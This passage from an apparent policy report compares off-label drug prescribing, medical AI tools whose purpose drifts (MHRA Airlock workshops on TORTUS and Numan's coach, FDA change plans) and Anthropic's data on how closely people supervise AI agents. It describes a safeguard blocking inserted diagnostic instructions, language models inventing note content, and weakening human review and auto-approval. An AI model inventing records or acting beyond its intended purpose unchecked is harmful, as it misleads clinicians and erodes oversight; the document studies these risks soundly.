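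In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report the miles driven with these systems on, along with incidents and crashes. In March 2026, the NTSB closed that recommendation and classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable. In the replacement recommendation, the NTSB asked for better recording of what a Level 2 system was doing but did not repeat the request for mileage.

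## Off-label medicines: what prescription records show

Unlike crash reports, prescription records include how many times people used the product. Where doctors also record the reason for each prescription, researchers can count off-label uses and compare how patients fared with off-label and approved uses.

### What doctors may prescribe and companies may promote

The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2019) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and their makers, while each state regulates its own doctors and pharmacies. A licensed doctor may therefore prescribe an approved drug off-label, except in a few tightly restricted circumstances, but companies may not freely promote off-label uses. *How Off-Label Use of Medicines Drives Health Care Use and Disability* (2023), from the American think tank ITIF, notes that AstraZeneca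 paid $520 million after a lawsuit accused it of unlawfully promoting off-label use of the antipsychotic Seroquel.

In January 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on what companies may tell clinicians about unapproved uses. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025) says it covers journal reprints, clinical guidelines, reference texts and digital resources. Companies generally need approval to market a drug for a new intended use. If a company follows the guidance's recommendations, however, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication alone as evidence of such a use, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*. The guidance did not take effect immediately; Mondaq's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Unapproved Uses* reported that it was still waiting for clearance from the White House budget office.

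Under these rules, a company can test a new use or let doctors adopt it untested. Gupta and Kao (2024) describe evidence that approval for a rarer disease may cost less and carry less risk, partly because the trials can be smaller. The company can still reach patients with more common diseases through off-label prescribing. The Congressional Research Service warns that once doctors have accepted a use, the company may decide not to pay for trials of it. The use can then remain untested for as long as the drug is sold.

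### How common off-label use is

Three studies help estimate how common off-label prescribing is. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), used a national survey in which American doctors reported their diagnoses and the drugs they prescribed. Eguale and colleagues (2012) used electronic records of 253,347 prescriptions from Quebec, where doctors must enter a reason for each new prescription (described in McGill University's *How common is off-label drug prescription?*). Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, matched about 1.6 million prescriptions from an American household survey to a database of approved uses.

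| Study | Setting | Off-label share | Part of off-label use without strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radley and colleagues | United States, 2001, 160 common drugs | 21% | 73% |
| Eguale and colleagues (2012) | Quebec, 2005–09, primary care | 11% | 79% |
| Blankart and Lichtenberg | United States, 2016–21, outpatients | 25% or 44% | Not measured |

The newest study has two figures because it used two definitions of on-label use. The narrow definition, which gives the 44 per cent figure, required the condition linked to the prescription to match an approved use. The broad definition accepted a match with any condition the patient had, so it misses some off-label use. For example, it counts a prescription as on-label if a patient with epilepsy takes an epilepsy drug for migraine.

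It is hard to tell whether off-label use is growing. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a study in which the American rate rose from 29.9 per cent in 1993 to 38.3 per cent in 2008. In their own data, the rate under the broad definition fell from about 27 per cent in 2016 to 22 per cent in 2021. The two studies used different data, so the figures do not form a single trend.

Off-label use with strong evidence behind it is arguably inside the validated domain. Excluding it leaves about 15 per cent of all use in the 2001 American data (73 per cent of the 21 per cent that was off-label) and about 9 per cent in Quebec. These are among the few real estimates of *q*, the share of use outside the tested conditions, for any kind of product. Off-label use varies widely between drugs. In Radley and colleagues' data, 83 per cent of the use of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, was off-label.

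Some doctors prescribe off-label without knowing it. In a national survey reported by American Medical News (2009), American physicians correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Better labels may not solve this. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite research finding that changes to policy and labelling did not reduce prescribing of a group of anaemia drugs for unsupported uses. Similarly, the drivers in Marberger's study reacted no differently after reading a fuller account of what their systems could not do.

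### Adverse events in the Quebec cohort

In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016), Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues then asked whether off-label prescriptions did more harm than on-label ones. The study covered 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions from Quebec primary care clinics between 2005 and 2009. The researchers tracked each prescription until the patient stopped the drug, the treatment ended or the study closed at the end of 2010.

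MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events* adds that 17,847 of the prescriptions, or 11.8 per cent, were off-label, and that 80.9 per cent of those lacked strong evidence. The 3,484 adverse events were cases in which a patient stopped taking a drug because of a harmful effect. The hazard ratios in the table compare each group with on-label use, after adjusting for differences such as the patient's sex and the number of drugs they took.

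| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 (comparison group) |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |

At these rates, out of 1,000 people who each took a drug for a year, about 15 would stop because of an adverse event if the use was on-label, and about 26 if it was off-label without strong evidence. The extra risk seems to come more from the lack of testing than from the lack of approval, since off-label use with good evidence had nearly the same rate as on-label use. That comparison is less certain than the others because the well-supported group had only about 3,400 prescriptions, and the confidence interval includes rates up to 38 per cent higher than on-label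 use.

The patients may also have differed from the start. Tobias Dreischulte, a pharmacist interviewed for The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, was not surprised by the result, because patients who receive drugs off-label are probably more vulnerable to side effects. That may be why companies left them out of their trials. The figures give this objection some support, since the rate for unsupported use was 74 per cent higher than for on-label use before adjustment and 54 per cent higher after it. Differences that the records did not capture could account for some of the remaining gap.

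Well-supported off-label use looked almost as safe as on-label use, which vulnerability alone would not explain unless the patients who received unsupported treatment were sicker than those whose off-label treatment was well supported. They may have been, since doctors often turn to poorly tested treatments when standard ones have failed. Doctors may also be quicker to stop a drug when they doubt it works, which would raise the count of adverse events for unsupported use. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that untested use carries more risk, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The study also did not measure how much the drugs helped.

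A drug approved for a patient's condition can still be unsuitable for that patient. Blankart and Lichtenberg found that 56.2 per cent of on-label prescriptions, compared with 48.8 per cent of off-label ones, went to patients who had another condition for which the label advised against the drug.

### Why a drug's uses spread

Djulbegovic and Paul (2011), in *From Efficacy to Effectiveness in the Face of Uncertainty*, attribute indication creep to a gap in medical evidence. Most clinical research measures efficacy, or whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions. Doctors need to know its effectiveness, or whether it will work for their own patients, who may be older or have other illnesses. Nobody can run a trial for every such question, so doctors extrapolate from the average result in one group to patients who differ from that group. Each extrapolation may be reasonable, even if together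 they lead doctors to prescribe the drug to patients very unlike those in the trial.

A doctor who learns that a drug stops bleeding in haemophilia may come to think it stops bleeding in general. This resembles Lee and See's description of trust with low specificity, in which people judge a machine as a whole even though its performance varies between settings.

*The Sources of Uncertainty in Medicine* (2011), a blog post about their article, objects that the article gives too little weight to the drug industry. Companies pay for much of the research, and doctors learn about it partly through marketing. In the blogger's view, marketers usually take an idea that doctors already have and push it further, and rarely invent a use themselves.

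The evidence on sales visits does not fit this well. According to ITIF's summary, a 2018 study by Shapiro found that visits by company representatives did not substantially increase off-label use and, if anything, shifted prescribing towards approved uses. But sales visits are only one kind of promotion, and the study provides little evidence about the influence of company-funded research or education.

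### Factor VIIa, from haemophilia to heart surgery

Recombinant factor VIIa is a synthetic version of a protein that helps blood to clot. The United States and Canada licensed it in 1999 for people with haemophilia who had developed inhibitors, antibodies that block the usual treatment. Doctors soon realised that it might also stop other kinds of bleeding (Lin, Moltzan and Anderson, 2012, *The evidence for the use of recombinant factor VIIa in massive bleeding*). It cost over 1,000 Canadian dollars per milligram.

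*Off-label use of recombinant factor VIIa in U.S. hospitals* (2011), by Logan, Yank and Stafford, estimated the drug's use from discharge records. Off-label use grew more than 140-fold between 2000 and 2008, from 125 cases to 17,813, according to Medical Xpress (2011). By 2008, 97 per cent of all hospital use was off-label, mostly for heart surgery, injuries and bleeding in the brain. Use for haemophilia had grown less than fourfold. Off-label use therefore made up at most about half of the total in 2000, so doctors had shifted towards unapproved uses rather than just using more of the drug for everything.

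Trials in these patients mostly came after use of the drug was already spreading, and the results for bleeding in the brain show that early findings can mislead. In a 400-patient trial that Lin and colleagues review, the volume of blood grew by 29 per cent in a day among patients who received a placebo and by 11 to 16 per cent among those who received the drug, and fewer patients on the drug died. A later trial of 841 patients found no benefit. At 90 days, 26 per cent of patients on a low dose and 29 per cent on a higher dose had died or were severely disabled, compared with 24 per cent on placebo. Arterial clots, which can cause heart attacks and strokes, affected 9 per cent of patients on the higher dose and 4 per cent on placebo.

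*Safety of recombinant activated factor VII in randomized clinical trials* (Levi and colleagues, 2010) pooled 35 placebo-controlled trials of the drug's off-label use, with 4,468 participants. Arterial clots occurred in 5.5 per cent of people given the drug and 3.2 per cent of those given placebo, or about one extra clot for every 43 people treated. Among people aged 75 or over, the rates were 10.8 and 4.1 per cent, or about one extra clot for every 15 treated. The drug did not increase clots in the veins. Novo Nordisk, the drug's maker, paid for the analysis, so commercial bias is unlikely to have inflated the risk.

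The risk of clots might have been acceptable if the drug had saved lives. *Systematic Review* (2011), by Yank and colleagues, found no reduction in deaths in any of the five off-label uses it examined, though most of the evidence was weak. The drug increased the share of patients with clots by about five percentage points after heart surgery, but in patients with injuries to the body it did not increase clots and made a serious lung complication less common. Canada's advisory committee on blood products, for which Lin and colleagues wrote, concluded that doctors should stop giving the drug to people without haemophilia to prevent or treat bleeding.

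This case has evidence for more of the steps between wider use and harm than the driving studies do. Hospital records show how off-label use spread, and randomised trials compare similar patients with and without the drug. If the pooled difference in arterial clots applied to all 17,813 off-label uses in 2008, the drug caused about 400 arterial clots in American hospitals that year. The true number could be well above or below this, because hospital patients differed from trial participants in age, illness and dose.

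Researchers are still testing one of these uses. In the FASTEST trial, doctors gave the drug or a placebo to 626 patients within two hours of the start of a brain haemorrhage. According to the American Heart Association's *FASTEST* (2026), the drug slightly increased the risk of life-threatening clots and did not improve how well patients functioned overall. University of Cincinnati's *Study* (2026) reports that the investigators stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit. They did see signs of benefit in patients treated within 90 minutes and in those whose scans showed a vessel still leaking. A second trial will cover these two groups. If the benefit is real, the validated domain will be a small part of the conditions in which doctors had been using the drug.

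Europe has already approved another formerly off-label use of the drug, for severe bleeding after childbirth. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (post authorisation) NovoSeven* (2022) records that one of the agency's committees recommended this use in April 2022. Wikkelsø and Stensballe, in *Rekombinant faktor VIIa ved post partum-blødning*, point out that the approval rested on one trial of 84 women, in which doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug. Women who got it needed fewer further treatments but had a higher risk of clots, and medical societies still advise keeping it as a last resort. A use can therefore be added to the label with less testing than some off-label uses have had.

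### When a drug gains a new approved use

Off-label use of factor VIIa spread without an upgrade to the drug. The closest thing to an upgrade in medicine is a follow-on approval, in which a regulator approves a new use for a drug already on sale, although the drug itself stays the same.

Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite (2021), in *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size*, identified 619 such approvals in the United States and used insurance data to see what followed. Before approval, patients with the relevant diagnosis made up 9.6 per cent of a drug's users on average. Approval raised that share by 4.1 percentage points, or about 43 per cent. On average, the share had not been trending upward before approval, and the increase came within about two quarters. The effect was largest when the new use was in a different disease area, and the researchers found no significant change when the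 approval only modified an existing use.

Doctors evidently respond when a regulator formally extends a medicine's approved uses. But the measured increase was in the newly approved use, so those patients were within the approved conditions. When the FDA approves a use that doctors have already adopted, off-label prescribing falls even if no doctor changes what they prescribe.

Approval for a second disease may encourage doctors to try the drug for a third, but this is harder to establish. UCLA Anderson Review describes it as almost certain for closely related cancers. Some genetic mutations can cause both breast and ovarian cancer, for example, so doctors are likely to use a drug newly approved for one to treat the other. In the study it summarises, doctors used 129 cancer drugs for an average of 9.7 conditions each, of which the FDA had approved three. These averages don't show whether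 a new approval led doctors to try a drug for more unapproved conditions.

HealthExec's *AIM* reports that in the 2012 Quebec study, 6.7 per cent of prescriptions for drugs with three or four approved uses were off-label, compared with 15.7 per cent for drugs with one or two. This is weak evidence against spread, because each added approval turns some off-label use into on-label use. The figures also compare different drugs, not the same drug before and after a change.

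Much of the spread to new uses may happen before regulators approve any of them. Berger and colleagues found that two quarters after a drug's launch, its original uses made up 57 per cent of prescriptions. Regulators had approved few new uses by then, so off-label use could account for most of the other 43 per cent.

Researchers could settle the matter by using insurance records to count, for the same follow-on approvals, prescriptions for diseases the drug was not approved to treat before or after. They could do the same when a company turns an injected drug into a tablet. This would be closer to a software upgrade, because the drug becomes easier to use while its approved uses may stay the same.

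### Where off-label use is right or unavoidable

AJMC's *Off-Label Use of Drugs* (2015) notes that doctors may already be using a drug for a condition when the regulator approves it for that use, because approval takes a long time. Berger and colleagues' data include patients who received a drug before its follow-on approval. If their doctors had waited, these patients would have gone without a treatment that later passed its trials.

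Cancer doctors often have no approved alternative to off-label prescribing. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite an estimate that 41 per cent of cancer drug use in American insurance data from 1997 to 2007 was off-label.

Children are in a similar position because companies have tested many drugs only in adults. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* notes that several paediatric guidelines recommend drugs off-label without mentioning it, so a doctor can prescribe off-label by following expert advice. The article also cites a review that found no good-quality evidence on whether off-label use causes more adverse reactions in children.

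*Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a small study of 230 patients at an Italian children's hospital, suggests that the risk of an adverse reaction rises with the number of drugs a child takes. Adverse reactions followed 13.0 per cent of off-label prescriptions and 13.4 per cent of on-label ones, but children who took two off-label drugs had about six times the odds of a reaction. Children who need several such drugs are probably more seriously ill and take more medicines in total, so off-label status may not be the cause.

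Banning off-label prescribing would remove the good uses along with the bad. The Congressional Research Service says this might hurt the public, partly because some uses are off-label only because no company has paid to add them to the label. In the worst case it describes, doctors widely accept a use that proper research would have shown to be useless or dangerous. Factor VIIa came close to this in heart surgery. The Quebec results suggest a policy aimed only at the four-fifths of off-label use that lacks strong evidence.

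### How far the comparison with AI systems goes

Makers of drugs and of AI systems both sell products that will be used outside the conditions they were tested in, and both earn money from that use. Regulators can put risky drugs under restricted-distribution programmes, but an ordinary tablet has no built-in check on the patient's diagnosis. Software could in principle check what someone is using it for.

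A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so a trial from ten years ago still applies to the tablets on sale today. A test of an AI model, including one used in a medical device, may not apply to the next version. Off-label use of factor VIIa grew 140-fold without any improvement to the drug, so when untested use of an AI system grows after an upgrade, some of that growth might have happened anyway.

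A trained prescriber decides whether a patient gets a drug, whereas most people who use an AI agent decide for themselves which tasks to give it. Prescribers prevent some bad uses, but the survey of American physicians suggests that they often don't know which uses the label covers. People without such training are unlikely to be better at recognising the limits of an AI system, particularly if its maker has never defined them.

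Medicine's other advantage is its records, though some are more useful than others. *Off-Label Medication* mentions 820 serious adverse events, 130 of them fatal, in the European database of suspected side effects between 2001 and 2004. That number, like a count of Autopilot crashes, is not enough to calculate a rate. The Quebec researchers could calculate one because doctors there recorded why they prescribed each drug and why a patient stopped taking it. A comparable record for an AI agent would include the purpose of each task, whether anyone had tested the agent on that kind of work, and whether the user later had to undo the result.

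## Medical software whose purpose shifts as functions are added

Medical software has a legally defined purpose, as a medicine does, but its maker can change what the software does after release. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, has been studying how such changes can take a product beyond its stated purpose. Its AI Airlock programme lets companies work through unsettled regulatory questions with officials. On 5 February 2026 it held a workshop on two products that use large language models. Participants included clinicians, academics, patient representatives and the companies.

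MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records participants' judgements rather than measurements, and MHRA notes that these judgements are not its policy.

### TORTUS, a tool that writes consultation notes

TORTUS transcribes a consultation and drafts a clinical note or referral letter, which the clinician must review before adding it to the patient's record. Its stated purpose is documentation, leaving diagnosis and treatment to the clinician. Its maker, TORTUS AI, has registered it in Class I, the lowest risk class, in which companies certify their own products.

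A tool that documents consultations could take on other functions in small steps. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which collects the companies' own accounts, lists functions that such tools may gain, including diagnostic coding, recommendations from clinical guidelines and ordering tests. If a patient describes chest pain, a tool that writes this down is documenting the consultation. If it proposes the code for angina, it is suggesting a diagnosis, and if it orders a heart scan, it is acting on that diagnosis. The participants did not agree on where documentation becomes decision support, but they thought closer integration with electronic records would make the tool's errors more serious.

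TORTUS AI argues that its tool can also stray from its purpose without any new function, because language models sometimes invent content. The company tested this on 580 real consultations by comparing each part of a note with the transcript and anything the clinician had typed in. It used a second language model to assess whether the unsupported parts could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. At least one such passage appeared in 39 per cent of notes with the product's two safeguards off, and in 20 per cent with both on.

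These passages are mostly better described as errors than as a change of purpose. In one flagged example, the note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. This false record could matter, but it does not make the tool a decision aid. In its introduction to the case study, MHRA similarly treats invented content as a safety risk to control, whereas outputs that a maker designs to guide decisions may extend the intended purpose. The figures also depend on the second model's assessments. TORTUS AI used a model because time was short, and another Airlock project found that model-based assessment is not enough on its own.

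The second safeguard blocks typed instructions that go beyond documentation, such as a request for the most likely diagnosis. It worked in simulated consultations, where the testers had inserted such instructions, but made no significant difference in real ones. The company says this is because real users rarely type such instructions. That may be right, but clinicians typed anything at all in only 87 of the 580 consultations, so the result is limited evidence of how they use the tool.

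The company's tests also differed from actual use in their mix of medical conditions. Its simulated consultations were heavily skewed towards infections, but when it sorted 53,681 real consultations from one week by specialty, heart and circulatory conditions were prominent, followed by mental health. As with the program that tells cats from dogs, good results on the first mix do not guarantee good results on the second. If the company repeated this count before and after releasing a new function, it could see whether clinicians had begun using the tool for different kinds of patient.

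### How better notes can weaken the review

The participants also described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians come to trust an accurate tool and stop checking its notes. A clinician who files notes unread is using the tool outside the conditions it was validated for, much like an inattentive driver in a Level 2 car. This is true even if the patient is ordinary and the tool has no new functions.

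An invented example shows how this could cancel out an improvement. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 10 per cent of notes and clinicians catch 80 per cent of those errors, so 2 per cent of notes enter the record with a serious error. An upgrade reduces the tool's error rate to 4 per cent, but clinicians now catch only 40 per cent of the errors, so 2.4 per cent of notes enter the record with one. The upgrade would help only if clinicians still caught more than half of the errors.

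The participants raised this as a possibility but did not measure it among TORTUS users. Laboratory research on monitoring reliable machines and the low detection rates in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts make it plausible. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) suggests tracking how long clinicians spend on each note and how much they edit. Both measures are ambiguous, because a better draft also takes less time and editing. Makers could get a clearer answer by planting known errors in practice notes and counting how many of the errors clinicians catch.

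The remaining errors also need to be compared with those clinicians make. Some of the programme's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99 per cent accuracy themselves.

### Numan's health coach

Numan, a digital healthcare provider, has an AI health coach called Nu in its app. Nu advises adults in the company's weight-loss programme on diet, exercise and habits. Some of these users take anti-obesity medicine. Numan regards Nu as a wellbeing product, so medical device rules do not apply to it. For the workshop, the company described four versions of Nu, ranging from general advice to a much more personal service.

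| Version | Information the coach would use | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No clinical or structured personal data | Fairly easy to justify as wellbeing support |
| 2 | Diet, sleep, activity or weight | Easier to justify than versions 3 and 4 |
| 3 | Blood test results reviewed by a clinician | Much closer to a medical device |
| 4 | Blood tests, plus a memory of the user's history | A further concern, since it might amount to monitoring |

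The participants discussed iron levels as an example. Explaining what iron does in the body is general education. Telling a particular user that their result points to iron deficiency comes close to a diagnosis, and recommending supplements goes further. If the coach follows the user's iron over several months, it begins to resemble medical monitoring. The coach's interpretation may also be wrong, because some diseases change what counts as a normal result and the coach may lack information about whether the user has one.

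The workshop did not find an exact point where explanation becomes medical interpretation. The Health Research Authority's *Why we're engaging with the AI Airlock* describes the same difficulty and adds that how a system frames a response can change what people think it is for. The user's situation matters too. Participants saw advice to walk 10,000 steps a day as lifestyle advice for most people, but thought it could be medical advice for someone on obesity medication. By that reasoning, even the first version of Nu could be close to giving some users medical advice.

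The MHRA concluded that features that each carry little risk can together change what a product is. It therefore considers periodic reviews of how features interact more reliable than separate reviews of each addition. This reasoning is close to Koops's account of function creep.

The later versions of Nu were hypothetical, and technical problems prevented a live demonstration of the prototype. The exercise therefore shows only how informed people would classify a described product, not whether patients would rely on the coach's explanations or come to harm.

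### Why the participants thought disclaimers were not enough

The participants thought that a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" could not keep a product from being a medical device, and that classification should depend on what the product does and the risks it poses. Under British law, as under the EU AI Act, a product's purpose depends on what its maker says about it, so a maker can describe it more narrowly than people use it. A test based on function would close that gap, but it would be harder to apply to language models, which can do many things their makers never planned.

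The participants were less consistent about wording. They did not think the phrase "You may have this disease" made a product medical, but they thought "You have this disease" did. A maker could exploit this distinction by adding "may" to every answer. The distinction also fits poorly with existing guidance, under which even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson. The participants gave wording much less weight when they later considered detailed product scenarios.

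Disclaimers may also fail to change what people do. The participants wanted makers to build in technical limits, such as restricting answers to specified uses or turning off diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools, though they worried that this could send users to unrestricted chatbots. They offered no data on how well disclaimers work, but Marberger's small driving experiment gives their view some support, since fuller warnings made no measurable difference to behaviour.

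### What marketing and labels show

*Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared public documents for 119 devices with substantial software. The FDA cleared them between November 2021 and March 2022 through its 510(k) route, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

For 15 of the 119 devices, or 12.6 per cent, the marketing used AI-related language although the clearance summary did not mention AI and the device was not on the FDA's list of AI devices. The marketing for another eight hinted at AI with words such as "smart". The remaining 96 were consistent, but 52 of them did not mention AI in either the marketing or the clearance summary. The 15 clear mismatches make up 22 per cent of the other 67 devices.

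Such a mismatch is not evidence of off-label use. One of the 15 devices was the NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures blood flow in the brain. Its advertising promised "cutting-edge AI", while its clearance summary mentioned only an algorithm, but a hospital could still use it exactly as the FDA had cleared it. Misleading marketing may raise expectations, but the researchers did not track what buyers did. Only about 1,100 of the 3,500 devices they screened had summaries available, so the sample may not be typical.

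Labels often leave it unclear which patients a device is meant for. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports on a study of 948 AI devices on the FDA's list up to November 2024. Only 4.4 per cent had labels that covered children, and 59.6 per cent had indications that did not mention age. Therefore, about 11 per cent of the devices that did mention age were labelled for children.

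If a device's label gives no age range, a hospital can't tell from the label whether using the device on a six-year-old is off-label. The maker may have tested the device only in adults, so the hospital could follow the instructions and still use it outside the conditions it was tested in. Makers also have a small incentive to leave children out, because the median review took 162 days for devices labelled for children and 134 days for others.

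Neither study measured how often clinicians use AI devices off-label, nor did the Airlock projects, so none of them provides a figure comparable to the 11 per cent that researchers found for off-label prescriptions in Quebec. The workshop participants suggested a system for reporting devices used outside their intended purpose. Like crash reports, it would reveal individual cases but not how often they occur.

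### Changes that a maker can plan in advance

In the United States, a maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under an exception called a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a list of future changes along with the device, and the maker can then carry them out without applying again each time.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of a plan for changing an AI device. The maker first specifies each change. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If the maker departs from the agreed method, for instance by testing against a different reference standard,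 it will probably need a new application.

The guidance illustrates the limits with invented devices.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable intensive-care patients | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | More smartphones, if their cameras meet a set standard | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
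| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection and more types of X-ray machine | Detection of collapsed lungs |

A plan may include some changes in use, such as improving a device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The device must stay within its intended use, and generally also within its indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. The FDA's reason is that it would be hard to judge in advance whether a device would still be safe and effective in a new use. In the X-ray example, the software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but the maker still needs a new review because the plan did not include detecting collapsed lungs.

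The FDA issued a new version of the guidance in August 2025. Makers can still carry out covered changes without a new application for each, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The limit on intended use comes from a law Congress passed in 2022, so revising the guidance cannot remove it. The FDA also planned to finalise guidance on change plans for medical devices in general, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

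These plans control what makers change and claim, but whether an upgrade causes harm also depends on how people use the software. In the intensive-care example, retraining had the side effect of enabling the alarm to predict instability. The maker is not allowed to advertise this ability without a new review, but a nurse who noticed that the alarm now sounded earlier could still start treating it as a prediction.

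A change in how people use a device can matter as much as a change in its software. DeepX, another Airlock participant, makes a tool that helps prioritise skin lesions for review. It explored whether a change plan could let clinicians confirm fewer of the tool's results over time. MHRA points out that reducing these checks might change the device's risks, and even its legal class, without any change to the model.

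Draft British regulations published in 2026 provide for change plans, but only for devices overseen by an Approved Body, an independent assessor, which excludes Class I devices such as TORTUS. If TORTUS AI added diagnostic coding, the company would be the first to decide whether its product still belonged in that class.

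## AI agents: usage records and incidents

Developers host many of the models that AI agents run on, so they can record much of what people do with those agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records to examine how closely people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It also covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or sending a message.

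### Approval and interruption

When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among people who had reached 750 sessions. The increase was gradual, which fits the slow growth of trust that Lee and See describe, though some users may only have been setting up the product the way they preferred.

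The two groups may also have differed from the start. The figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five or more a day. People who use an agent that heavily may already have been more willing to let it run. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by following the same people over time.

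Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

That may be true, but a rate per turn can be misleading. If experienced users' turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions as beginners' turns, experienced users interrupt less often per action. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 per cent, users had enough help to carry on alone.

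*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an independent study of developers who work with coding agents, found that the agents' autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. This suggests that people set permissions more by habit than by the risk of the task. A developer who gets used to auto-approve on a practice project may leave it on when working on a live system. Only 20 per cent of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had no record to check afterwards.

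Developers may also overestimate how carefully they check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites eye-tracking research in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

### Longer working time without jumps at each release

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

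The rise was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during this period. If each better model had led people to hand over much longer jobs, there should have been a jump at each launch. This suggests that other things also mattered, such as growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious projects and improvements to the software around the model.

The smoothness is weaker evidence against a slow effect of upgrades than against an immediate one. In Lee and Moray's model, trust takes time to adjust to a change in performance, so the response to one release could merge with the response to the next. Anthropic also says Claude Code's efficiency improves daily. Frequent small upgrades would produce a smooth line even if each one widened use a little.

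Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and a 45-minute turn may be spent on work that testers have covered well. The figure also fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

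Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 50 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and in its tests no users interrupt the model and its actions have no real consequences.

If there is an overhang, people can keep extending their use long after the last upgrade, because the system can already do more than they ask of it. But a system that fails half the time on a type of task has not been shown to work well enough on it, so some of the unused autonomy may lie outside the validated domain.

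### Who uses the agents, and for what

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls by customers' agents. The rest were spread over fields such as customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, none of which made up more than a few per cent. In the sample, 0.8 per cent of actions (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications, and it could not always tell real work from a test.

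A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the calls, though Anthropic found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may give the least supervision to tasks in which mistakes are hardest to spot.

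Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent. The share devoted to operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, grew from 14 to 21 per cent. Writing and data analysis roughly doubled, from about 10 to 20 per cent.

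These figures show a shift towards work in which an error can affect a running system or a document that no automatic test will check. They do not show that upgrades caused the shift, since new users were joining throughout. They also do not give the share of use outside the validated domain, because nobody has published which of these tasks count as tested.

Anthropic inferred the user's occupation in about 70 per cent of sessions. People in software-related jobs were the largest group, followed by those in business and finance. Outside software, use grew fastest among people in management, sales and law. The study counted a session as a "verified success" only if there was evidence such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's explicit confirmation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs met this standard 34 per cent of the time, and others 29 per cent.

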